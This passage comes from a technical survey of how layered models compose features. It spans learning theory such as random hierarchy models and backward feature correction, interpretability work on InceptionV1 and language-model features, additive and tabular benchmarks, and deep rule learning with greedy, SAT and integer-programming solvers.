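- **Correlation.** The output correlates with the lower-level parts of the target, so a lower layer can learn something useful before the upper layers have learned anything.
- **A clean signal.** When a lower layer fits the output, it doesn't also absorb parts of the target that belong to higher levels.
- **Identifiable features.** A lower layer that fits the output well ends up with features that later layers can use. In the random hierarchy model, this means that patches from different symbols must give different class probabilities.

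The signal in the random hierarchy model is clean because the class affects a patch only through the patch's parent symbol. Given that symbol, the choice among its m expansions is random and independent of the class. Parity, by contrast, does not satisfy the correlation condition.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues prove that the conditions are sufficient but do not claim they are necessary. The proof assumes the designer knows s and can therefore cut the input into the right patches. It covers randomly drawn rules when the number of symbols, the number of rules and the patch size all grow with the logarithm of the input length. It gives no lower bound for shallow networks, so the m^(sᴸ) scaling remains a conjecture.

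Other hierarchies lack the correlation that the proof relies on. In *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, Li and Mossel (2025) study functions built by nesting non-linear functions of separate, independent inputs. They show that these functions are noise sensitive, meaning that small random changes to the input make the output hard to predict. From this they derive lower bounds on the resources needed to learn the functions, including with neural networks. The bounds apply to agnostic learning, in which the labels need not follow any such function exactly.

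For a different family of functions, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved both that deep networks can learn and that shallow ones fail. With eight inputs, each 1 or −1, one function in the family is a weighted sum of these three lines:

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈

x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈

x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

The last line alone is parity, which gives a learner no simpler feature to find first. In the sum, each pair in the top line correlates with the output, so a learner can find the pairs first, then multiply pairs to get the groups of four, and finally multiply those groups together. This reduces the number of combinations to search, and the reduction grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 64 inputs, there are 635,376 possible groups of four, but only 496 ways to multiply two of the 32 pairs already found.

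Ren, Wang and Lee prove that a network whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs can learn such functions from polynomially many examples when a tailored method trains it layer by layer. They also prove that networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can't even approximate these functions closely. This second result assumes limited weights and smooth units, so it doesn't apply to networks such as InceptionV1, whose units replace negative results with zero.

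### Getting more information about the middle levels

In all these proofs, the network receives one output per example. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) considers what becomes learnable when every example comes with all the labels that apply to it. A photograph of a car, for example, would also have labels for wheels, windows, dark areas and curves. The simplest labels are simple functions of the input, and every other label is a simple function of labels lower in the hierarchy. A function is "simple" here if it is the sign of a low-degree polynomial.

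Daniely proves that layerwise training of a residual network can learn all the labels from polynomially many examples. In a residual network, each layer adds its output to its input, so later layers can still use earlier results. The training algorithm has no information about which labels depend on which. The first layer learns the simplest labels, and later layers use its predictions to learn harder ones.

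One level of the hierarchy takes several layers of the network. A prediction of 0.5 for a label whose true value is 1 has the right sign, but it may be too imprecise for the next level to build on. Further layers move it closer to 1, for instance by approximating the function 1.5x − 0.5x³, which takes 0.5 to about 0.69 and, applied a second time, to about 0.87.

With enough labels, the hierarchy can be extremely deep. Daniely shows that the output of any polynomial-size logic circuit belongs to some learnable set of labels. Earlier results of this kind covered only functions that logarithmic-depth circuits can compute. Parity also becomes learnable if the labels include the inputs and all the intermediate concepts, such as h₁, h₂ and h₃.

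The labels also don't have to match the circuit's steps one for one. Daniely models a human teacher who is only partly aware of how they recognise a car. Each extra label in this model is a majority vote over a random selection of the circuit's internal values. Enough of these labels still give a learnable hierarchy with high probability.

Daniely calls the supervision extremely strong, since a training photograph usually has only one label. It is still unknown whether gradient descent on a neural network succeeds with one positive label per example. The proof also uses a non-standard error function, and its bounds are polynomial but probably far from the best possible. Requiring more labels does help make models interpretable, because people have already named the intermediate concepts.

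A network can also generate its own intermediate targets. In the random hierarchy model, the class is a weak guide to the lowest-level patterns because L random choices separate them. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, use a nearby target instead. Their algorithm predicts a symbol in a neighbouring patch, groups the patches that lead to the same predictions, and replaces each patch with the name of its group. It then repeats the procedure on the shorter string, so that both the input and the target move up a level. The distance between them stays the same at every level, and the number of examples is about

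v m³,

apart from logarithmic factors, however many levels there are. With eight symbols per level, s = 2 and m = 4, this is 512. Training on class labels needs about mᴸ examples per class, which is 1,024 for five levels and about a million for ten.

Korchinski and colleagues prove the result for the grouping algorithm, under assumptions about how evenly patches occur and how clearly their contexts differ. In experiments, a neural network built to imitate the algorithm had the same m³ scaling, as did data2vec, an existing method that trains a network to predict its own internal representations. The algorithm recovers every level below the class, but the names of its groups are arbitrary, so a person would still have to work out what each group means. Connecting the top level to the classes would also need some labelled examples.

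### How each layer makes the next step smaller

The random hierarchy model uses discrete symbols, but Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, find a similar process for functions of continuous inputs. In one example, d inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution. The target function computes √d weighted sums of the inputs, combines them into a single number h using a cubic polynomial, and outputs tanh(h), a smooth S-shaped function of h.

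If d is 10,000, the number of quantities that matter falls from 10,000 to 100 and then to 1. Dandi and colleagues call this number the effective dimension. If h were known, a method would need very few examples to learn the final curve, but it first has to find the 100 weighted sums and then h.

Leaving out constants, the number of examples depends on how far down this sequence a method can go:

- A method with fixed features needs about d², or 100 million, to do better than chance, and then learns only a quadratic approximation.
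- A network with one hidden layer finds the 100 weighted sums after about d^1.5, or one million. It can then fit a cubic approximation in those 100 quantities, but the next improvement takes about d³, or a trillion.
- A network with two hidden layers also finds the weighted sums after about one million examples. With the same number it can compute h in its second hidden layer, after which it can learn the whole function.

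Dandi and colleagues prove the full sequence for a network with two hidden layers, trained one layer at a time on a somewhat simplified target, with several technical adjustments to the training. For deeper targets, they prove only that a network can learn the next feature if it already represents the features below it perfectly. In their simulations, training all the layers together in the ordinary way showed the same reduction in dimension. Their assumptions exclude parity-like targets such as the sign of h₁h₂h₃, where each h is now a continuous feature.

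### When upper layers have to correct lower ones

Layerwise training fixes a feature before the features above it exist. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, show how this can go wrong when the signal is not clean. Their example is the function

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

The natural way to learn it is to find the feature x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ first, and then to combine that feature with x₃² and square the result. But a lower layer trained alone tries to explain as much of the whole output as it can, including the part that needs the upper layer. Its best fit of degree four could be something like

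(x₁² + √0.1 x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴,

which mixes x₃ into a feature where it doesn't belong. If training fixes this feature and moves on, every later layer builds on the mistake.

When all the layers train together, the upper layers gradually learn the squared term. This removes the term from the error that the lower layer is trained to reduce, so the lower feature moves back towards x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction.

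They also looked for it in networks trained on images. In AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, they trained only the first layer for 80 passes through the data and kept the other layers frozen. That layer's features picked up some meaningful patterns and then stopped improving. When they continued training with all the layers, the first-layer features improved again. This evidence is based on comparing pictures of the features, but it fits the explanation in the polynomial example.

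Allen-Zhu and Li prove that joint training can learn a class of such functions in polynomial time. With L layers, the functions are polynomials of degree 2ᴸ, and methods with fixed features need a number of examples or steps that grows roughly as d to the power 2ᴸ, where d is the input dimension. The theorem requires L to grow more slowly than log log d, which is only about 4 in base two when d is a million. The proof also uses a specialised variant of gradient descent.

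Each level of the target must also contribute much less than the level below it, a condition that Allen-Zhu and Li call an information gap. A large gap helps because the lower features are then nearly right from the start and the upper layers have only small errors to correct. They find a similar pattern of shrinking contributions on the CIFAR image sets. A network with two hidden layers correctly classifies more than 75% of CIFAR-10 images, while going from seven layers to eight adds less than one percentage point.

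Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that layerwise training could learn their functions in polynomial time, but they haven't proved that it can't. Ren, Dandi and colleagues point out that a designer can sometimes keep the signal clean by limiting what each layer can fit. Simple layers are also easier to read, so the same restriction could help make a model interpretable. But the restriction has to exclude the right things. In the polynomial example, the lower layer was already limited to degree four, and what it learned still included x₃.

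## How much feature composition real networks and tasks use

Researchers built most of the hierarchies in the previous section into artificial functions. Photographs, text and medical records aren't guaranteed to contain such hierarchies. What trained networks contain is also a separate question from what their tasks need, because a network may learn readable intermediate concepts that its task doesn't strictly require, and a task may require several levels of features that nobody could name.

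### The car detector and its parts

InceptionV1 learned its car detector from ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each connection from a lower feature to the detector is a small grid of weights, one for each position in the patch of image that the detector covers. The lower feature excites the detector where the weight is positive and inhibits it where the weight is negative. Olah and colleagues could therefore read the layout of a car from the weights. The window feature excites the detector at the top of the patch and inhibits it at the bottom, and the wheel feature does the opposite. A car-body feature also excites the detector, especially towards the bottom.

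This reading is only as reliable as the labels on the lower features. To check a label, Olah and colleagues generated images that activate a unit as strongly as possible and looked at which photographs activate it most. For curve detectors, they also drew artificial curves at many angles and rotated photographs until one detector stopped responding and the next one started. They then set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the learned one. But the curve detectors have many smaller connections whose role nobody has worked out.

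A larger circuit spanning four layers recognises dog heads. It detects left-facing and right-facing heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, then merges the two into units that respond to either. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced this arrangement, since the network could have responded to any mix of eyes, fur and snout, regardless of their positions.

### Superposition

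InceptionV1 has a car detector in one layer, and in the next layer it spreads the car feature over units that detect dogs. This is an example of what Olah and colleagues call superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons that also represent other features.

A layer with two neurons can store three features in this way. It gives each feature a direction in the plane of the two neurons' activities, with 120 degrees between them:

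a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later unit reads a feature by multiplying the two activities by that feature's coordinates and adding the results. If only a is present, the readings for a, b and c are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative readings with zero correctly leaves only a. If a and b are both present, the activities are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which still identify the right features, but at half the strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and both activities are zero, the same as when none is present.

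Superposition therefore causes little interference when features rarely occur together, as with cars and dogs in photographs. Larger layers can also represent far more features this way, because a layer of n neurons has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

The hierarchy's features no longer correspond to units, so researchers first have to recover the directions that represent them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activities as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and a single feature often splits into several narrower ones when the dictionary is larger. The number of levels a hierarchy appears to have can therefore depend partly on the dictionary's size.

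### Chains and groups of features in language models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced chains of features through Claude 3.5 Haiku. They represented the model's activity on a prompt as sparse features and estimated how much each active feature contributed to later ones. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for the intermediate concept "Texas" became active and contributed to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

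This is good evidence of composition, because changing the middle step changed the output to match. But each such graph covers a single prompt, and the researchers concluded that a faithful description of the model would apparently need an enormous graph.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for structure within single layers. They studied fairly small language models: versions of GPT-2, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Part of each layer in these models is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which computes the activities of thousands of neurons and adds up their outputs. Shafran and colleagues recorded every neuron's activity for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, in a set of sentences. They arranged the results in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column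 per token, and approximated it as

A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a group of neurons that tend to be active together, and the method keeps only the strongest 1% of its entries, or 5% in GPT-2. Y has no negative entries and gives the strength of each group at each token, so the tokens with the largest values show what a group responds to. The language model GPT-4o-mini described each group from these tokens, then wrote sentences that did or didn't fit the description. More than three quarters of the groups responded more strongly to the sentences that fit.

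To look for a hierarchy, Shafran and colleagues applied the same method to Z itself, using 400 groups, then 200, 100 and 50. In GPT-2 Small, groups for single days merged into groups for parts of the week, which then merged into a group for days in general.

They then tested the weekday groups in GPT-2 Large by amplifying some of the neurons while the model continued the words "I think that". Amplifying the neurons shared by all seven days raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Monday raised Monday's score by 2.0 and lowered the others by 0.1 to 1.2. The other days followed the same pattern, with two small exceptions. Thursday's neurons also raised Wednesday's score a little, and Saturday's neurons also raised Sunday's.

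So "Monday" consists of a general part and a specific part, and both affect the output. This is closer to a taxonomic hierarchy than a compositional one. The neurons are in the same layer and act at the same time, so the model doesn't compute "Monday" from an earlier "weekday" feature the way it computes "Austin" from "Texas".

A broader test used 873 sentences about everyday things and their parts, such as cars and tyres. Shafran and colleagues amplified each broad group and listed the 50 tokens whose scores rose most, then listed the top ten for each narrower group linked to it. In Llama 3.1, the broad group's list contained 46% of the narrower groups' tokens on average, compared with 5% when they paired it with random groups. In Gemma 2, the figures were 37% and 0%. Shafran and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the model and isn't an artefact of the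 method. But the comparison is a fairly weak test, because the method approximates each narrow group as a mixture of broad ones, which would produce some overlap anyway. The broad group's list also lacked more than half of the narrower groups' tokens on average.

### Classifying photographs patch by patch

The dog-head circuit keeps track of where each part of the head is. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how accurate a model can be if it ignores the arrangement of parts altogether. Their BagNets cut a photograph into small overlapping patches, score each patch separately for every category, and average the scores:

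score for class c = (1/N) Σₚ w_c · φ(p).

N is the number of patches, φ(p) is a list of 2,048 features of patch p, and w_c holds the weights for class c. The features come from a modified ResNet-50, a standard deep network for images. In most of its layers, Brendel and Bethge used filters that process one position at a time in place of filters that combine neighbouring positions, so no feature can depend on anything outside its patch.

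The BagNet models used patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, on ImageNet images 224 pixels wide. With 17-pixel patches, each covering about 0.6% of the image, a BagNet reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right category is among the model's five best guesses. This was the level of AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, which cover about 2% of the image, it reached 87.6%. Older classifiers that counted local features without regard to position had reached at most 75%, and VGG-16, an ordinary deep network, scored 90.1%.

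The final sum makes a BagNet's decisions easy to trace, because each patch contributes a fixed amount regardless of the rest of the image. It also means that five unconnected wheels would provide more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. Brendel and Bethge also found that BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, from fingers in front of a greenish background, because people like to pose with their catch. In another image, the green edges of sliced cucumber led a BagNet to predict "Granny Smith" when the correct label was "cleaver".

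VGG-16 works in a similar way. Brendel and Bethge scrambled the layout of photographs with an algorithm that roughly preserves local texture, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although many of the images became hard for people to recognise. In another test, they blanked out patches one at a time and then all together. If a model simply adds up evidence, the effect of blanking them all equals the sum of the separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated more from this sum, so they do combine distant parts of an image to some extent.

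ImageNet can therefore be solved fairly well with hardly any long-range composition. A BagNet misclassifies about a quarter more images than VGG-16 (12.4% compared with 9.9%), and part of that difference may be because it can't use the arrangement of parts across patches. The result also doesn't show whether short-range composition is needed, since a deep network turns the more than a thousand pixels in each 33×33 patch into features before the sum. In the terms used here, a BagNet is additive across patches and layered within them.

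The car detector is compatible with these results, because training can produce a feature that requires windows above wheels even if a classifier that ignored their positions would get most of the same photographs right. Brendel and Bethge suggest giving networks tasks that local clues can't solve, as one way to get them to learn more about how parts fit together.

### Additive models on tables

People have often already done much of the feature composition in a table by choosing what its columns record. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a continuously updated benchmark for tabular data. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51, each with 500 to 250,000 training examples. The datasets they dropped included duplicates, artificial data and tables made from images or other non-tabular sources.

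TabArena ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. It treats each dataset as a contest between every pair of methods, and a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. A random forest with default settings always has 1,000 points. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a new model for tables, gives results for 99 methods as of November 2026, including explainable boosting machines (EBMs), the additive models with curves learned by boosting:

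| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained network) | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,476 | 1,464 | 1,670 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| EBM (additive model) | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

TabPFN-3.5 ran with default settings. The other models' scores are for tuned versions that average the predictions of several configurations. Averaging helps accuracy, but it makes an EBM harder to interpret than a single fitted EBM, and in classification the average is no longer exactly additive.

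By these ratings, LightGBM should beat an EBM on about 71% of datasets. The figure is 66% for classification and 89% for regression, where the target is a number. The regression result is uncertain because it is based on 13 datasets, and the 95% interval for the EBM extends almost 190 points below its score.

Elo counts wins but ignores their size. The leaderboard also reports how much the best method on each dataset would reduce a given method's error. The average reduction is 20.6% for the EBM, 17.1% for LightGBM and 7.6% for TabPFN-3.5. This means that, roughly, the EBM's error on a typical dataset is 4% higher than LightGBM's and 16% higher than TabPFN-3.5's. An EBM often loses to boosted trees, but usually not by much. It also performs about as well as a plain neural network, which scored 1,271 with the same tuning and averaging.

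These comparisons provide only limited evidence about feature composition. Boosted trees are flat too, so composition can't explain their advantage over EBMs, which most likely comes from combining more inputs at once. RealMLP has layers, but its expected win rate against LightGBM is only 59%. On this evidence, learning intermediate features from a single table of this kind brings a small gain at best.

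Erickson and colleagues reported in 2025 that pretrained networks were strongest on small datasets, and by November 2026 these networks led the whole leaderboard. TabPFN-3.5 is further ahead of LightGBM than LightGBM is ahead of the EBM. It was pretrained on many other tables, so its lead may reflect that pretraining more than any hierarchy in the tasks.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

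Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth. Many models often fit a dataset about equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. She also points out that data analysis takes several rounds. People who can read a model notice errors in the data or missing columns, and fixing these may improve accuracy more than switching to an opaque model would.

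Critics answer that her strongest cases use tables whose columns are already meaningful. In a well-known example, a short list of rules uses a defendant's age, sex and number of previous offences to predict rearrest about as well as a commercial risk score does. Nobody could write comparable rules over pixels.

TabArena tests Rudin's claim where it should be easiest to defend, because Erickson and colleagues left out data such as images. The claim holds up fairly well against boosted trees, which outperform the EBM slightly on average in classification and by more in regression. It looks weaker against the pretrained networks of 2026. But the benchmark tests only part of her argument. Erickson and colleagues ran every method on the existing columns, and they note that feature engineering could improve the results and change the ranking. An analyst who studied an EBM's curves and then added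 a better column might close some of the gap. The averages also don't rule out that a particular dataset has an accurate simple model that the EBM's training didn't find.

Rudin's reply for images is a type of network that she and her colleagues developed, which learns typical patches, called prototypes, for each class. To recognise a bird, the network compares parts of the photograph with its prototypes and adds up the similarities. A user can see which part resembled which prototype. Rudin and her colleagues reported accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks on bird species.

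Brendel and Bethge doubt that these explanations are as clear as they look. The network measures similarity as a distance between internal representations, after many layers of processing, so two patches can be close without sharing anything a person would recognise. A user who sees a wing next to a prototype wing may assume they match in colour when the network is responding to texture or lighting.

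The same objection applies to part of a BagNet. Its sum is readable, though it is 2.5 percentage points less accurate than VGG-16, and the gap would be larger against more accurate networks. But the 2,048 features it adds up come from a deep network that nobody can easily read. The heat map for a tench can show that the fingers raised the score for tench, but to find out how the network recognised them as fingers, someone would have to trace its layers, as Olah and colleagues did for the car.

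Rudin's image models show that the last step of a deep classifier can be made readable without losing much accuracy. But the critics are right that this works only because a deep network has already turned the pixels into useful features. Making those features readable too is harder. One approach is to train networks whose internal circuits are simple enough to follow.

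## Rules and programs that define their own intermediate concepts

People can read if-then rules and short computer programs line by line, and in both, one line can use a result that another line defines. A learner that wrote its own definitions of this kind would compose features in a form people could inspect. Researchers have worked on this since the 1980s, calling it constructive induction when the learner builds new features, and predicate invention when it works with logic programs, where a predicate is a property or relation that a rule can test.

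### Naming a pattern that recurs

The basic step is to find a pattern that several rules share, give it a name and use the name in its place. Seidl, in *Reason with SAT for Rule Learning*, gives a set of eight flat rules that come in pairs, identical except that one tests a and the other tests b. A learner can define a new concept h₁ that holds if either does:

| Flat rules | After naming h₁ |
|---|---|
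| if a, c and e, then yes | if a, then h₁ |
| if b, c and e, then yes | if b, then h₁ |
| if a, c, f and g, then yes | if h₁, c and e, then yes |
| if b, c, f and g, then yes | if h₁, c, f and g, then yes |
| if a, d and e, then yes | if h₁, d and e, then yes |
| if b, d and e, then yes | if h₁, d, f and g, then yes |
| if a, d, f and g, then yes | |
| if b, d, f and g, then yes | |

The flat version has 28 conditions and eight conclusions, for a total of 36 symbols. The new version, including the definition of h₁, has 16 conditions and six conclusions, for a total of 22.

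Naming "c or d" as h₂ in the same way brings the total down to 17 symbols. Seidl's layered version also names a third concept, h₃, which holds if e holds or if f and g both hold. That removes one condition but adds one rule, so the total stays at 17. Defining h₃ therefore has no benefit for a learner that only shortens its rules, although some readers may find the resulting rule, "if h₁, h₂ and h₃, then yes", the clearest.

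Several systems from the 1990s did this by scanning finished rules for conditions that often occurred together. As with parity, a layered formula can be exponentially smaller than its DNF, and a result cited in *The Sum-Product Theorem* (2016) shows that it never has to be larger.

But a learner that compresses finished rules has to find the flat rules first. For the parity of 20 inputs, it would need more than half a million of them before it could start compressing. To get the full benefit of intermediate concepts, a learner has to learn them together with the rules that use them.

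### Deep rule networks

Beck and Fürnkranz built a simple learner that does this to test whether depth helps. Their deep rule networks alternate layers of ANDs with layers of ORs. Each connection has a weight of 1 if the unit includes that input and 0 if it ignores it. A network with a single hidden layer of ANDs and an OR at the output is an ordinary flat rule set. The deep versions have three or five hidden layers, each smaller than the one before.

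One concept from their experiments takes nine flat rules, with 23 AND and OR operations in total. The layered version needs only 11. With names for its two inner parts, it looks like this:

- p holds if b and i both hold, or c holds, or j holds.
- q holds if i holds and b does not, or d does not hold, or h holds.
- The answer is yes if p and q both hold, or if b, d, f and h all hold.

Eight of the nine flat rules pair a way of satisfying p with a way of satisfying q, and the other is the last condition in the list. A ninth pairing has no rule because it would require b to be both true and false.

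Training starts from random weights and uses a greedy search:

1. Take a batch of 50 training examples.
2. Try flipping each weight in the network, one at a time, and measure the accuracy on the batch.
3. Keep the one flip that improves accuracy most.
4. Repeat until no single flip helps, then move on to the next batch.

After five passes through the data, the search finishes with a round on the whole training set. Beck and Fürnkranz used the same procedure for flat and deep networks, so that any difference in accuracy would come from the structure.

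They generated 20 artificial tasks from random networks with five hidden layers and ten Boolean inputs, which have 1,024 possible combinations. They decided against parity because its intermediate concepts provide no information to guide a greedy search. They checked that every task had a flat solution with at most 20 rules, the number available to the flat network. They trained each network on half of the combinations and tested it on the other half.

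The average accuracy was 0.950 with three hidden layers, 0.947 with five and 0.939 for the flat network. Each deep version beat the flat one on 15 of the 20 tasks. But two standard flat learners, the rule learner Ripper and the decision-tree learner CART, did better than all three networks, averaging 0.959 and 0.964. Even on these tasks, which were generated by deep networks, better search improved accuracy more than adding layers did.

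Beck and Fürnkranz also tried six real datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Five hidden layers | Three hidden layers | Flat network | Ripper | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car evaluation | 90.0 | 90.2 | 85.7 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| Connect-4 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 73.3 | 82.0 |
| Chess endgame | 96.7 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 98.1 | 98.9 |
| Mushrooms | 100.0 | 97.8 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
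| Tic-tac-toe | 89.6 | 92.0 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 92.2 |
| Votes | 96.6 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 88.0 | 92.9 |

The five-layer network beat the flat one on four of the six datasets. Its clearest success was on votes, where it also beat CART. Beck and Fürnkranz suspect that a software bug explains Ripper's poor results on votes and Connect-4.

The flat network's two wins have plausible explanations. In tic-tac-toe, the learner only has to list the ways to get three in a row, and any two squares in a line have just one square that completes it. In Connect-4, by contrast, a pair of neighbouring pieces can be part of several lines of four, so a detector for the pair could be reused. The columns of the chess dataset are features that people refined over several rounds until a decision tree could learn the endgame from them, so most of the feature composition happened before training. Beck and Fürnkranz think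 learning the same endgame from the pieces' positions is far beyond current rule learners.

### Why extra layers make the search harder

The layered version of the 23-operation concept is shorter but not easier to find. Beck and Fürnkranz calculate that a layered network needs at least 215 correctly set weights to represent the concept, compared with 189 for a flat one. The networks in their main experiments also have spare units, so the flat one has 420 weights and the one with five hidden layers has 1,322. Each step of the greedy search tries every weight, recalculating the whole network's output each time.

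Most of these trials also change nothing, because a unit in a lower layer affects the answer only if active connections carry its output all the way up. To add a useful concept made of two inputs, the search has to connect both inputs to a unit and then connect that unit to something above it. The greedy search never makes the first of these flips if accuracy improves only after the last one.

Backpropagation partly solves this problem for ordinary neural networks, but it relies on small changes to the weights, which are impossible when a weight can only be 0 or 1. Beck and Fürnkranz suggest using the type of error to narrow the search for weights to flip. If the network wrongly outputs yes, for example, only flips that make it stricter can help, by adding a condition to an AND or removing an option from an OR.

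Training one layer at a time makes each search smaller, but it requires a signal other than the final answer to identify which rules would make good building blocks. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an early attempt that trained every layer of rules to predict the final answer and passed the predictions to the next layer as inputs. This prevented the network from discovering complex intermediate concepts. A concept like h₁ in Seidl's example gives little information about the answer on its own, so a rule learner that looks for good predictors may not select it.

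A later system called CORD had more success. It uses a strong flat learner for each layer and alternates between ANDs and ORs. In *Towards Deep and Interpretable Rule Learning*, Fürnkranz reports that it usually beat learners restricted to an OR of ANDs or an AND of ORs. Adding layers beyond the standard three gave modest, inconsistent improvements, even in carefully tuned networks. He concludes that there are reasons to expect deep rule sets to outperform flat ones in some cases, but no convincing evidence yet.

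Although layers shorten the description of the whole model, Fürnkranz also points out that they can lengthen the explanation of a single decision. A flat rule set for parity may be enormous, but one rule is enough to explain any positive answer. In the layered version, the reader has to understand every intermediate concept used to reach that answer.

### Rule learning with exact solvers

A greedy search can get stuck, so some researchers use general-purpose solvers instead. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and either finds values for its variables that make it true or proves that none exist. In Seidl's method, the variables include every possible connection in a layered network of ANDs and ORs, and each training example adds the requirement that the network's output match the label. The solver returns either a network that fits every example or a proof that no network of that size and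 shape can.

An AND unit outputs "true" on an example as long as it has no connection to an input that is false in that example. In the bottom layer, the inputs come directly from the data, so the formula is a list of connections that must be off. One layer up, the inputs are the outputs of other units, which differ between examples and depend on connections the solver has not chosen yet. The formula therefore has to link each unknown connection to an unknown input separately for every example.

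A perfect fit also doesn't settle which concepts are the right ones. Seidl illustrates the method with four examples that have seven inputs each:

| a | b | c | d | e | f | g | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |

The layered rule with h₁, h₂ and h₃ fits all four examples, but so does the single rule "if a and f, then yes". More examples would rule out many such alternatives, though probably not all. Seidl lists minimising the network, exploiting symmetries and allowing units to share structure as ongoing work.

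Mixed integer linear programming can include a preference for short rules from the start. It minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints, where some variables have to be whole numbers. Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, use it to choose all the rules of a flat network together. They minimise

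errors + α √(n/m) × (number of conditions in the rules),

where n is the number of training examples, m is the number of inputs, counting negated ones separately, and α is 0.06. On Beck and Fürnkranz's artificial tasks, each condition then costs as much as about 0.4 errors. A rule with three conditions is worth adding only if it corrects at least two examples. With enough time, the solver can prove that no other set of rules has a lower total.

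On those 20 tasks, the best version averaged 99.6% accuracy with a six-minute time limit. The figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier results, because Pammer and colleagues trained on 90% of the combinations instead of half. But it shows that flat rules can capture concepts generated by deep networks almost perfectly if the search is good enough. The method also matched or beat every competitor on nine real datasets, averaging 99.0%, compared with 97.3% for CART, 94.3% for Ripper and 97.5% for a SAT-based method also restricted to flat rules.

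The solver can be slow. On a dataset with more than 48,000 examples, it reached only 80.3% accuracy after two hours, compared with 85.2% when it started from Ripper's rules. Part of the problem is that reordering the rules doesn't change the model, so the solver may spend time on equivalent arrangements. A set of 20 different rules can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Pammer and colleagues reduced this problem by randomly removing some of the connections that Ripper had not used, which raised accuracy to 85.5%.

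Exact optimisation of this kind has so far covered only flat rules, and the constraints show why. For a positive example k in which input i is false, one of them is

wᵢⱼ ≤ 1 − hₖⱼ.

Here wᵢⱼ is 1 if rule j includes input i, and hₖⱼ is 1 if rule j applies to example k. The constraint prevents both from being 1. It is linear because the input is known from the data to be false. In a second layer, the input would be another rule's output, which is a variable, so some constraints would contain a product of two variables. Such a product is usually made linear by adding a variable for it. In the five-layer network from Beck and Fürnkranz's main experiments, the first two hidden layers have 512 possible connections between them, which could mean about half a million extra variables for 1,024 examples. Each layer also adds its own interchangeable units. Pammer and colleagues leave deeper networks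 to future work, and plan to optimise one part of the network at a time.

### Logic that gradient descent can train

Another option is to let the weights take values between 0 and 1 during training, so that backpropagation works, and turn the result into rules afterwards. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, treat each weight as a probability. In an AND unit, Aⱼ is the probability that input j is a necessary condition. If cⱼ is the probability that input j is true, then the unit's output is

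(1 − A₁(1 − c₁)) × (1 − A₂(1 − c₂)) × ... × (1 − Aₙ(1 − cₙ)).

This assumes that the conditions are independent. When Aⱼ is 0, its factor is 1 and the unit ignores the input. When Aⱼ is 1, the factor is cⱼ, so the output can be high only if the input is likely to be true. An OR unit works in a similar way:

1 − (1 − O₁c₁)(1 − O₂c₂) ... (1 − Oₙcₙ).

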